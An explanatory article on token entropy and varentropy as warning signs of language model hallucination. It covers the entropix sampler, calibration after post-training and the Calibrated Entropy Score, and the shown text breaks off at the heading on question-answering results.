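# Token entropy as a warning sign of language model hallucination, and the entropix sampler

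## Logits, entropy and varentropy

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so calculating the entropy takes little extra work, and many researchers have proposed it as a warning sign of hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or lack support. They expect a model that is about to invent a date to spread its probability over many dates. Varentropy measures how uneven the spread is. In 2024, the open-source project entropix used both measures during text generation to decide how to pick each token.

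Experiments have to settle whether a wide spread warns of a false statement. But some of the confusion about these measures concerns what they mean, and a little arithmetic clears that up.

### From logits to a chosen token

The list of tokens a model can produce is its vocabulary, and it is long: *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 128,256 as a typical size. For each entry the network outputs a raw score, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the whole list into probabilities. Writing zᵢ for the logit of token i,

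pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and τ is the temperature, normally 1. Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every one of them changes nothing.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses the example of a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will raise, cut or hold interest rates. Suppose the next token is "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. Logits of 2.0, 1.31 and 0.21 would produce these probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, while a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that temperature never changes the order of the tokens. At very high temperatures the tokens become almost equally likely,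 and as the temperature approaches zero the top token's probability approaches 1.

A sampler is the rule for choosing one token from these probabilities. Greedy choice always selects the most probable token, so it produces "raise" every time, whatever the temperature. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it produces "raise" in about six runs out of ten. Many systems first limit the list to the k most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 (top-p, or nucleus sampling). The chosen token then joins the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position, so an odd choice early on changes every later distribution.

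### Surprisal, entropy and varentropy

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability:

sᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In the interest-rate example "raise" has a surprisal of 0.74 bits, "cut" 1.74 and "hold" 3.32. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability, and varentropy is the variance of the surprisal around that average:

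H = Σ pᵢ sᵢ

V = Σ pᵢ (sᵢ − H)²

Here H is 1.30 bits and V is 0.66 bits squared. Pesaranghader and Li give the entropy as 0.90 because they use natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one nat squared is about 2.08 bits squared, so a threshold for either measure is hard to interpret without its unit.

The term varentropy predates its use on language models. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) defines it for continuous distributions. Reeb and Wolf (2013) study the same quantity in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, where they call it the "variance of the surprisal".

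Surprisal is a property of a single token, whereas entropy and varentropy are properties of the whole distribution and can be computed before the sampler picks a token. In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) ran the 320-token preamble of the US Declaration of Independence through a model with 135 million parameters. The mean entropy was 1.70 nats, while the mean surprisal of the tokens in the text was higher, at about 2.46 nats (the natural logarithm of their reported perplexity, 11.75). Reversing the word order made the next token harder to predict, raising mean entropy to 6.33 nats and mean varentropy from 3.46 to 8.63.

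A few made-up distributions give a better feel for how H and V move separately.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy H (bits) | Varentropy V (bits²) |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.9999, one at 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.018 |
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | 1 | 0 |
| Eight tokens at 0.125 each | 3 | 0 |
| One token at 0.8, and 1,024 tokens sharing 0.2 equally | 2.72 | 23.04 |

Varentropy is zero for the equal splits because every token has the same surprisal. It is also close to zero when one token is nearly certain, because the rare alternative has almost no weight in the average. *Entropix*, a blog walk-through of the sampler's code, notes both cases.

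In the long-tailed distribution in the bottom row, the leading token has a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.32 bits. Each of the 1,024 others has a probability of about 0.0002 and a surprisal of 12.32 bits, exactly 12 more. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 12.32, or 2.72 bits. When surprisal takes only two values, its variance is the product of their probabilities times the square of the gap between them, so the varentropy V is 0.8 × 0.2 × 12², or 23.04.

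Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits, close to the long-tailed distribution's 2.72 bits, although only the long-tailed distribution has a clear favourite. Varentropy distinguishes the two cases, which is a fair reason to compute it alongside entropy.

### What high varentropy means

Varentropy is zero when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, even though the two are equally likely alternatives. High varentropy therefore does not mean that the model is split between a few good options, although Ahmed and colleagues describe it as a mark of "competition between alternatives".

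Uneven two-way contests do not rescue the reading. Call the smaller probability r. The two surprisals then differ by log((1 − r)/r), and

V = r(1 − r) · [log((1 − r)/r)]²

At r = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so V is zero. As r approaches zero, the squared logarithm grows, but r(1 − r) shrinks faster, so V also approaches zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − 2r) · ln((1 − r)/r) = 2, which puts the peak between these two points, at r ≈ 0.083. The varentropy there is 0.439 nats squared, or 0.914 bits squared, the maximum for any distribution over two tokens.

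Reeb and Wolf find the largest possible varentropy for any number of outcomes and prove that only one shape of distribution reaches it, in which one outcome is more likely than the rest and the rest are equally likely. For eight tokens, the maximum is about 3.7 bits squared. For 1,025 tokens it is about 27, so the long-tailed example, at 23, is close to the maximum. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens it is about 74, reached when the most likely token has a probability of roughly 0.58.

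The demonstration on the Declaration of Independence fits this explanation better than its original interpretation. Its mean varentropy of 3.46 nats squared is about 7.2 bits squared, assuming natural logarithms, as the accompanying perplexity formula implies. By Reeb and Wolf's formula, a distribution needs at least 26 tokens with nonzero probability to reach that value, so many tokens must have contributed at some positions in the text. A few likely tokens can occur alongside a long tail, but then the tail raises the varentropy.

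This matters in practice because software often discards the tail. *TreeAdv* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, computes entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens, the number its text-generation software was set to return. For the long-tailed distribution, this method would give an entropy of 0.30 bits instead of 2.72. Varentropy would fall even more, from 23 to about 0.7, after rescaling the 20 remaining probabilities to sum to one. Varentropy computed from an interface that returns only a short list of probabilities is therefore a different quantity from the varentropy of the full distribution.

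### Varentropy and temperature

In nats, varentropy exactly equals the rate at which entropy rises with temperature, measured at temperature 1.

The derivation is short. Let β = 1/τ, and let Z be the sum in the softmax denominator, Z = Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ). The surprisal of token i is then ln Z − βzᵢ. Averaging over tokens gives

H = ln Z − βμ

where μ is the average logit, weighted by probability. Mattei and Loureiro's first lemma, a standard result from statistical physics, supplies the two derivatives needed: the derivative of ln Z with respect to β is μ, and the derivative of μ is Var(z), the probability-weighted variance of the logits. So

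dH/dβ = μ − μ − β Var(z) = −β Var(z)

Since β = 1/τ, its derivative with respect to τ is −1/τ², and the chain rule gives

dH/dτ = Var(z)/τ³

*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same derivative to prove that a language model's next-token entropy never falls as temperature rises. A token's surprisal is ln Z − zᵢ/τ, and ln Z is the same for every token, so the varentropy, which is the variance of the surprisal, is V = Var(z)/τ². Therefore dH/dτ = V/τ, and at τ = 1 the slope is V. (In bits the slope is V × ln 2, because V is in bits squared.) Reeb and Wolf note that physicists call V the heat capacity.

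In the interest-rate example, varentropy is 0.315 nats squared, so raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 should add about 0.032 nats of entropy. The actual rise is slightly smaller, 0.028 nats (from 0.898 to 0.926), because the slope declines along the way. In the long-tailed distribution, the same temperature change raises the combined share of the 1,024 unlikely tokens from 20% to 35%, and the entropy from 2.72 to 4.41 bits. The entropy of eight equally likely tokens stays at 3 bits at any temperature. When varentropy is high, then, a small change in temperature greatly changes which tokens the sampler is likely to pick.

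All of this concerns a single next-token distribution. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a higher temperature does not necessarily make the text more varied overall. A different token at one position changes the distributions at later positions, which may be narrower.

Varentropy is calculated only from the probabilities at the current position, so it does not measure uncertainty about later tokens. After "she was born in the city", the token "of" may be close to certain, with entropy and varentropy both near zero, even if the name of the city, one token later, is very uncertain. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which looks for traces of uncertainty in a model's internal activations, treats the entropy of the current prediction and the entropy one position ahead as separate quantities and tests for each independently. The activations might hold some information about later tokens. Any correlation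 between varentropy and problems later in the text would have to be shown empirically in language models, because the definition does not imply one.

### Three quantities called variance

"Variance" turns up in this literature with at least three meanings, and they can disagree completely.

Varentropy at temperature 1 is, as the derivation showed, the variance of the logits with each token weighted by its probability. The variance of the raw logits across the vocabulary weights every token equally, so the two can differ greatly. In the long-tailed distribution, the leading logit is 8.32 above 1,024 identical ones. The varentropy is 11.1 nats squared, but the unweighted variance is only 0.07 because 1,024 of the 1,025 logits are the same. If instead two tokens have equal logits and 1,022 others have logits 30 lower, the unweighted variance is about 1.75 and the varentropy is practically zero.

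Pesaranghader and Li list "abnormally high logit variance" among the signs of unstable reasoning but give no formula. If they mean the unweighted variance across the vocabulary, a high value could easily indicate confidence instead, because doubling all the logits quadruples that variance and raises the probability of the top token.

*Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (Kumar, 2025) measures how much a token's log-probability varies across repeated generations. It generates three answers to each prompt, records the log-probability of the token that each answer has at a given position, and flags the position as hallucinated if the variance of the three values exceeds 0.5. At the first position, all three runs share the same context, so this variance is a rough sampled estimate of varentropy. With three runs, the estimate is too low by a third on average, and lower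 still when top-k and top-p remove the tail. From the second position on, the preceding tokens may differ between runs. The fifth token can be a surname in one answer and a comma in another, and the variance is then calculated from probabilities in unrelated contexts.

On 100 questions whose answers were not in the supplied passage, Kumar's rule flagged 72% of the tokens from GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) and 27% of those from the much larger Mistral 7B. These percentages measure how often a variance exceeded a threshold. Kumar calls them hallucination rates, but nobody checked the flagged tokens against the truth. Testing whether a signal detects hallucination requires labels that do not come from that signal.

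### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination labels follow different definitions. According to the history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

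Hallucination here means a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Researchers usually divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meanings of these terms have shifted. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows a newer scheme, in which an intrinsic hallucination is unsupported by the supplied text and an extrinsic one is unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. A summary that adds a fact missing from the document is extrinsic under the old scheme and intrinsic under the new.

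The rule for counting a response as an error can differ between datasets, even within one study. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as an error on one dataset if human annotators found at least one unsupported passage in it. On another, the error is a short answer that doesn't match a reference, and on a third, it is answering a question about something nonexistent as though it were real. A detector may do well under one of these rules and badly under another, so each result should be reported with the rule used.

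Some of the strongest models still hallucinate often, at least when they can decline to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model with that rate answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30. The lowest rates on the same test are about 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4.

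### Scoring a detector

Most studies of these signals report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

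Suppose the detector uses entropy, and three hallucinated answers score 2.9, 1.8 and 0.4 bits while four correct answers score 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer at 2.9 scores higher than all four correct ones, the one at 1.8 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only one. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in eight of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The hallucinated answer at 0.4 bits is a confident error, and any entropy threshold low enough to catch it would also flag three of the four correct answers.

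AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change with the unit of the scores or with how common hallucinations are. This makes results easier to compare, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of correct ones. If half of all answers are hallucinated, four out of five flags are right. If only 5% of answers are hallucinated, about one flag in six is right, though the AUROC is the same.

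A score can also reach a respectable AUROC by tracking response length instead of uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures alongside a baseline that only counted the tokens in each response. For Llama-2-13B, on the dataset where one unsupported passage makes a response an error, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.75 and beat every uncertainty measure. Longer responses have more room for an unsupported passage. The error rate was 27% among the shortest fifth of responses and 85% among the longest. Among responses of similar length, the token count was barely better than chance, at 0.54 to 0.57. Any score that adds up over the tokens of an answer can benefit from response length in the same way.

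## From an uncertain next token to a false statement

Token entropy could be a warning sign of hallucination because of how language models learn. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of text, so the model's probabilities come to track how text continues. "The capital of France is" nearly always leads to "Paris", so "Paris" ends up with nearly all the probability. If the collection mentions somebody's birthday once or not at all, the model has learned what a date looks like but not which date is right, and it spreads its probability over many dates, which makes the entropy high. Whichever date the sampler draws is probably wrong, so high entropy where the text states a fact would mark a likely error.

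This argument depends on five assumptions, and using it to change how a model writes adds a sixth. Each has counterexamples.

1. The probabilities are calibrated: of the answers given 70% probability, about 70% are right. But when GPT-3.5 gave medical exam answers a probability of about 0.96, only 55% were right, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023).
2. Uncertainty about the token is uncertainty about the fact, not the wording. But a model answering a question about the capital of France may split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The".
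3. Errors come with uncertainty. But a model can repeat a common misconception from its training text with a probability near 1.
4. The signal appears at or before the false word. But in "She won the prize in 1987", the entropy may rise only at the year, when the false part is that she won at all.
5. One threshold serves across models and tasks. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, as *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports.
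6. Changing the sampling at that moment improves the text. But when Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, steered an image-captioning model strongly away from high-entropy predictions, 28% of its captions became generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

### Lack of knowledge and freedom of wording

The second assumption fails so often because entropy doesn't distinguish between a model that is unsure of a fact and one that has many suitable words to choose from. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two sentences about lakes. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of only 5% on "Finland", the low probability is a useful warning, because the lake is in Sweden.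 If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5% on "lakes", nothing is wrong, because the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and other words that fit equally well.

A model's uncertainty about the next token is epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric if it remains because many continuations are valid. More training can reduce the epistemic part, and Ahdritz and colleagues used this to label tokens. They took tokens at which a small model was uncertain and checked the entropy of a larger model from the same family. Where the larger model was nearly certain, they concluded that the small one lacked some knowledge. A threshold on the small model's entropy separated these tokens from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing. The team had deliberately chosen tokens within a narrow band of entropy, which made them harder to separate this way, but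 the result still shows that two tokens with the same entropy can be uncertain for different reasons.

The same team had more success with a test based on copying. They put one of the model's own candidate answers earlier in the prompt and asked for the next token again. If the added text is "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", the model should strongly favour "Sweden", since only one country can be right, but if it is "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the model can still continue with "cities". This test reached about 0.70 on LLaMA models but failed on the Pythia family, which tends to repeat whatever is in the prompt. Simple classifiers that used the small model's internal activations did far better and were almost perfect on Wikipedia text. The activations evidently contain information about the kind of uncertainty that entropy does not capture.

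An older approach needs several copies of a model, each trained from a different random starting point. Write pₘ for the prediction of copy m, M for the number of copies and p̄ for their average prediction. Then

knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual copies, estimates the aleatoric part. Xiao and Wang give an example with three copies and three possible tokens, where each copy puts 98% probability on a different token. The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, but each copy's entropy is only 0.16 bits. The remaining 1.42 bits come from disagreement between the copies. If all three copies had predicted an even split, the total would still be 1.58 bits, but the disagreement would be zero. Someone with only one of the confident copies would see 0.16 bits and get no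 warning.

However, a fact can be missing from all the copies without causing them to disagree. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, all the copies would probably spread their probability over the calendar in much the same way. With so little disagreement, the formula would count the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the person has one correct birthday.

Differences in wording can also raise the entropy of whole answers, even when the answers mean the same thing. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* addresses this with semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping sampled answers by meaning.

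### Early studies

Researchers tested the link between entropy and error before chatbots were common, on systems that caption images, describe tables, translate, and transcribe speech. Xiao and Wang grouped the words in image captions by the entropy of the prediction that produced them. A person judged whether each verb suited the image, and unsuitable verbs counted as hallucinations. Among verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less (the unit is probably nats), 0% to 3% were hallucinations, depending on which of four models wrote the captions. Above 4.0, the share was 22% to 44%. The trend is clear, although it rests on only 400 labelled captions per model. Even in the top group, most verbs were suitable, so flagging every verb in that group would have produced more false alarms than correct warnings.

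They found a similar pattern in sentences that a model wrote to describe Wikipedia tables. Raters judged 99% of the lowest-entropy sentences faithful to the table, 79% of those in the middle and 41% of the highest. Fluency also fell, from 100% to 87% to 46%. High average entropy was a sign of bad sentences in general, and this model, a recurrent network, wrote many more clumsy ones than current systems do. Current models' false sentences are usually fluent, so they lack the clumsiness that helped make detection easy in 2021.

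Xiao and Wang also compared the two kinds of uncertainty using ensembles of five captioning models. Disagreement between the models correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. Both correlations are weak, but the one for disagreement was stronger for every model.

Xiao and Wang then used uncertainty to guide beam search, a common alternative to random sampling that keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. They subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each partial text's score. With the strongest penalty on disagreement, hallucinations in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%, and the number of objects in the captions fell from 7,328 to 6,493. If the percentages are shares of those objects, the captions lost about 170 hallucinated objects and about 670 real ones. In the table task, a mild penalty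 raised faithfulness from 79% to 84% but cut fluency from 92% to 83%. Doubling the penalty lowered faithfulness to 80% and fluency to 73%. Avoiding uncertain words made the text somewhat more accurate, mostly because the text contained less information.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tried to detect individual wrong tokens in speech transcripts, which can be checked against a reference transcript. They used ensembles of six models and scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the error rate on this measure, which was 3.8% of tokens on clean recordings. Entropy scored 34.7%, and the surprisal of the chosen token scored slightly higher, at 36.3%. They explain that entropy indicates how likely an error is at a position, while the chosen token's probability concerns that particular token.

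The difference was much larger for whole translations. The uncertainty estimates were scored by prediction rejection ratio, which is 0% when an estimate carries no information about quality and 100% when it ranks the outputs perfectly. For English to German, the average entropy across positions scored 28.1%, while the probability of the chosen words scored 45.8%. Entropy also depends on the valid words that the model didn't use, and translation has many of these because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways.

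Malinin and Gales also gave French sentences to the English-to-German models, which had not been trained to handle them. The models copied the French into the output with high confidence. Measures of total uncertainty tended to be lower for the French sentences than for normal English ones, so their AUROCs for detecting the French were only 0.19 to 0.27. The best measure of disagreement between models reached about 0.8.

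In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) hypothesized that a model that has learned an answer should give it every time, while one that hasn't should hallucinate many different answers. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy over whole answers by averaging the answers' total surprisals. On trivia questions, entropy was lower on average where the model was right. On Python programming problems, the AUROC for predicting correctness from entropy fell as the models grew, because larger models found many different correct programs. They concluded that answer entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models.

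### How to measure calibration

The first assumption is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions. The answer is a single letter, so the probability of the next token is the probability of the whole answer, and wording plays no part. Kadavath and colleagues sorted each model's preferred answers by probability and divided them into ten groups of equal size. For each group k they compared the average probability, cₖ, with the share of answers that were right, aₖ. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the K groups:

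ECE = (1/K) Σ |aₖ − cₖ|

For example, the expected calibration error (ECE) can be calculated for two groups of 50 answers. In the first group, the average probability is 0.90 and 40 answers (0.80) are right, a gap of 0.10. In the second, the average probability is 0.60 and 32 answers (0.64) are right, a gap of 0.04. Because the groups are the same size, the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.07.

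A low ECE does not guarantee a good detector. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out that ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, if training pushes all the probabilities up but keeps their order, the ECE gets worse and the AUROC stays the same. A warning sign can therefore still work after some loss of calibration, but a given threshold no longer has a stable meaning.

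There is good reason to expect a language model to be calibrated after pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence in all such cases would make its predictions fit the training text better, so pretraining should already have made this correction if it is easy to learn.

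The results of Kadavath and colleagues fit this. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. But calibration depended a good deal on format. It was worse when the model had to write out the answer instead of giving a letter, and when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

### Post-training and calibration

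Few people use a base model straight from pretraining. Developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, which is a different goal from matching the training text. The interest-rate example shows how this can affect entropy.

Suppose that "raise" is the right continuation in 60% of such cases, "cut" in 30% and "hold" in 10%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns exactly these probabilities. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer, sampling from those probabilities earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46 points on average, while always answering "raise" earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on "raise", which reduces entropy from 1.30 bits to zero but still leaves 40% of the answers wrong.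 Real post-training need not go this far, but Kadavath and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated". Post-training made its calibration significantly worse, even though the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

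Some of this damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Post-training had therefore mostly sharpened these models' distributions. GPT-4 seems to have been harder to correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its own probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

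Work on newer models mostly agrees with OpenAI's result and extends it to open-ended questions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches them to follow requests, were not reliably calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that base models would be poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step. A model can correct its confidence only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer, and that is hard when the answer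 depends on a long chain of reasoning.

Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of further training Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning on the same data made the model more accurate, but the AUROC of its confidence stayed at about 0.81. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank only because accuracy rose, so a falling ECE does not show that confidence has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), a reward based on token-level confidence improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. The choice of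 reward seems to matter more than whether the training uses reinforcement learning.

The position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states more broadly that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, but it still cites the GPT-4 report for this. It adds a newer finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

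Outsiders cannot easily check how far the damage goes in the strongest models of late 2026. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities. Where interfaces do return them, a correction for the particular model can help. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, a recalibration scheme brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks, though it was still 7.4% on a set of medical questions. But no correction based on confidence alone can rank the 45.7% of MMLU questions on which GPT-4o Mini's confidence was exactly 1.0, because they are all tied.

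### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

Restoring calibration would not stop hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. Suppose the training data contain N examples, and let s be the share whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

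error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, 20% of them facts that appear once, and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%.

Facts that appear once matter because their share estimates how many facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate for a different purpose. If many species in a sample turn up only once, the sample probably missed many more. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" every time, but its output would differ greatly from the training text, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as all probabilities above a certain threshold are scaled up. If the slope isn't zero, a small change of scale would reduce the loss, so pretraining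 should push δ towards zero.

Entropy should catch these falsehoods. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, which gives about 8.5 bits of entropy across the tokens of the date. For facts of this kind, the model's lack of information makes errors inevitable and also makes entropy a useful warning.

However, this kind of calibration means agreement with the training text, and real training text contains mistakes. If most pages repeat a misconception, a base model that matches them will repeat it with low entropy. GPT-4's post-training weakened entropy as a warning sign, but it also removed some errors that would not have shown up as high entropy. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions on the TruthfulQA test, and OpenAI saw large improvements after RLHF.

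Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to the way developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Training under this rule would reward a model for tracking that chance, which ordinary right-or-wrong marking does not do.

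## Scoring a whole answer in one pass: the Calibrated Entropy Score

Each token in an answer has its own entropy, and detectors usually average these values into one score. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that averaging discards useful information. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) also takes account of the answer's most uncertain token. It needs only a single pass because it uses the probabilities the model computes while writing one answer.

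### Perplexity and length-normalised entropy

CES builds on two older scores. For an answer of m tokens, with surprisal sₜ and entropy Hₜ at position t, both in nats,

perplexity = exp((1/m) Σ sₜ)

length-normalised entropy = (1/m) Σ Hₜ

If every token in an answer had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model had tossed a coin at each position. Both scores divide by m, so an answer doesn't get a high score just for being long.

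But dividing by length can hide a doubtful word. Suppose a model is unsure of a name, with an entropy of 2 nats, and nearly sure of every other token, at 0.1 nats each. In a five-token answer the average is 0.48 nats. In a 50-token answer it is only 0.14, although the model is just as unsure of the name.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested surprisal with and without dividing by length on 15 combinations of model and dataset. The total surprisal of the most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for the mean surprisal per token. Length may explain part of this gap. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) was above 0.3. An eight-word sentence containing a one-word reference answer scores only 0.22, so it counts as wrong even if it is true. Longer answers also tend to have a higher total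 surprisal, so this scoring rule makes total surprisal look like a better detector of errors than it is.

### Calculating the score

CES needs a reference distribution. A judge, either a person or another model, marks a set of the model's answers as correct or hallucinated. The token entropies from all the correct answers go into one pool, and F(x) is the share of the pool at or below x. For a new answer,

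CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that a hallucination is more likely.

Suppose the pool contains ten entropies: 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5 nats. A new answer has four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.1. Its mean is 0.6, and six of the ten values in the pool are no higher, so F(mean) is 0.6. Its maximum is 2.0, and nine of the values are no higher, so F(maximum) is 0.9. The CES is √(0.6 × 0.9), or 0.73. If all four tokens had an entropy of 0.6, the mean would be the same, but the maximum would be 0.6 and the CES would be 0.60. Length-normalised entropy gives both answers the same score.

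A CES of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of hallucination. Nor does it give a false alarm rate, because F describes single tokens, not the means and maximums of whole answers. The maximum also tends to grow with answer length. Even if every token entropy were a random draw from the reference distribution, the expected value of F(maximum) for an answer of m tokens would be m/(m + 1), which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.98 for 50. Long correct answers therefore tend to score higher on this part of the formula than short correct ones.

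Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of combining summaries such as the mean, median and maximum. This formula ranked best on average, but the comparison used the same data as their main results. They also tested an unsupervised version, which skips the judging and pools the entropies from all the answers.

### Results on question answering

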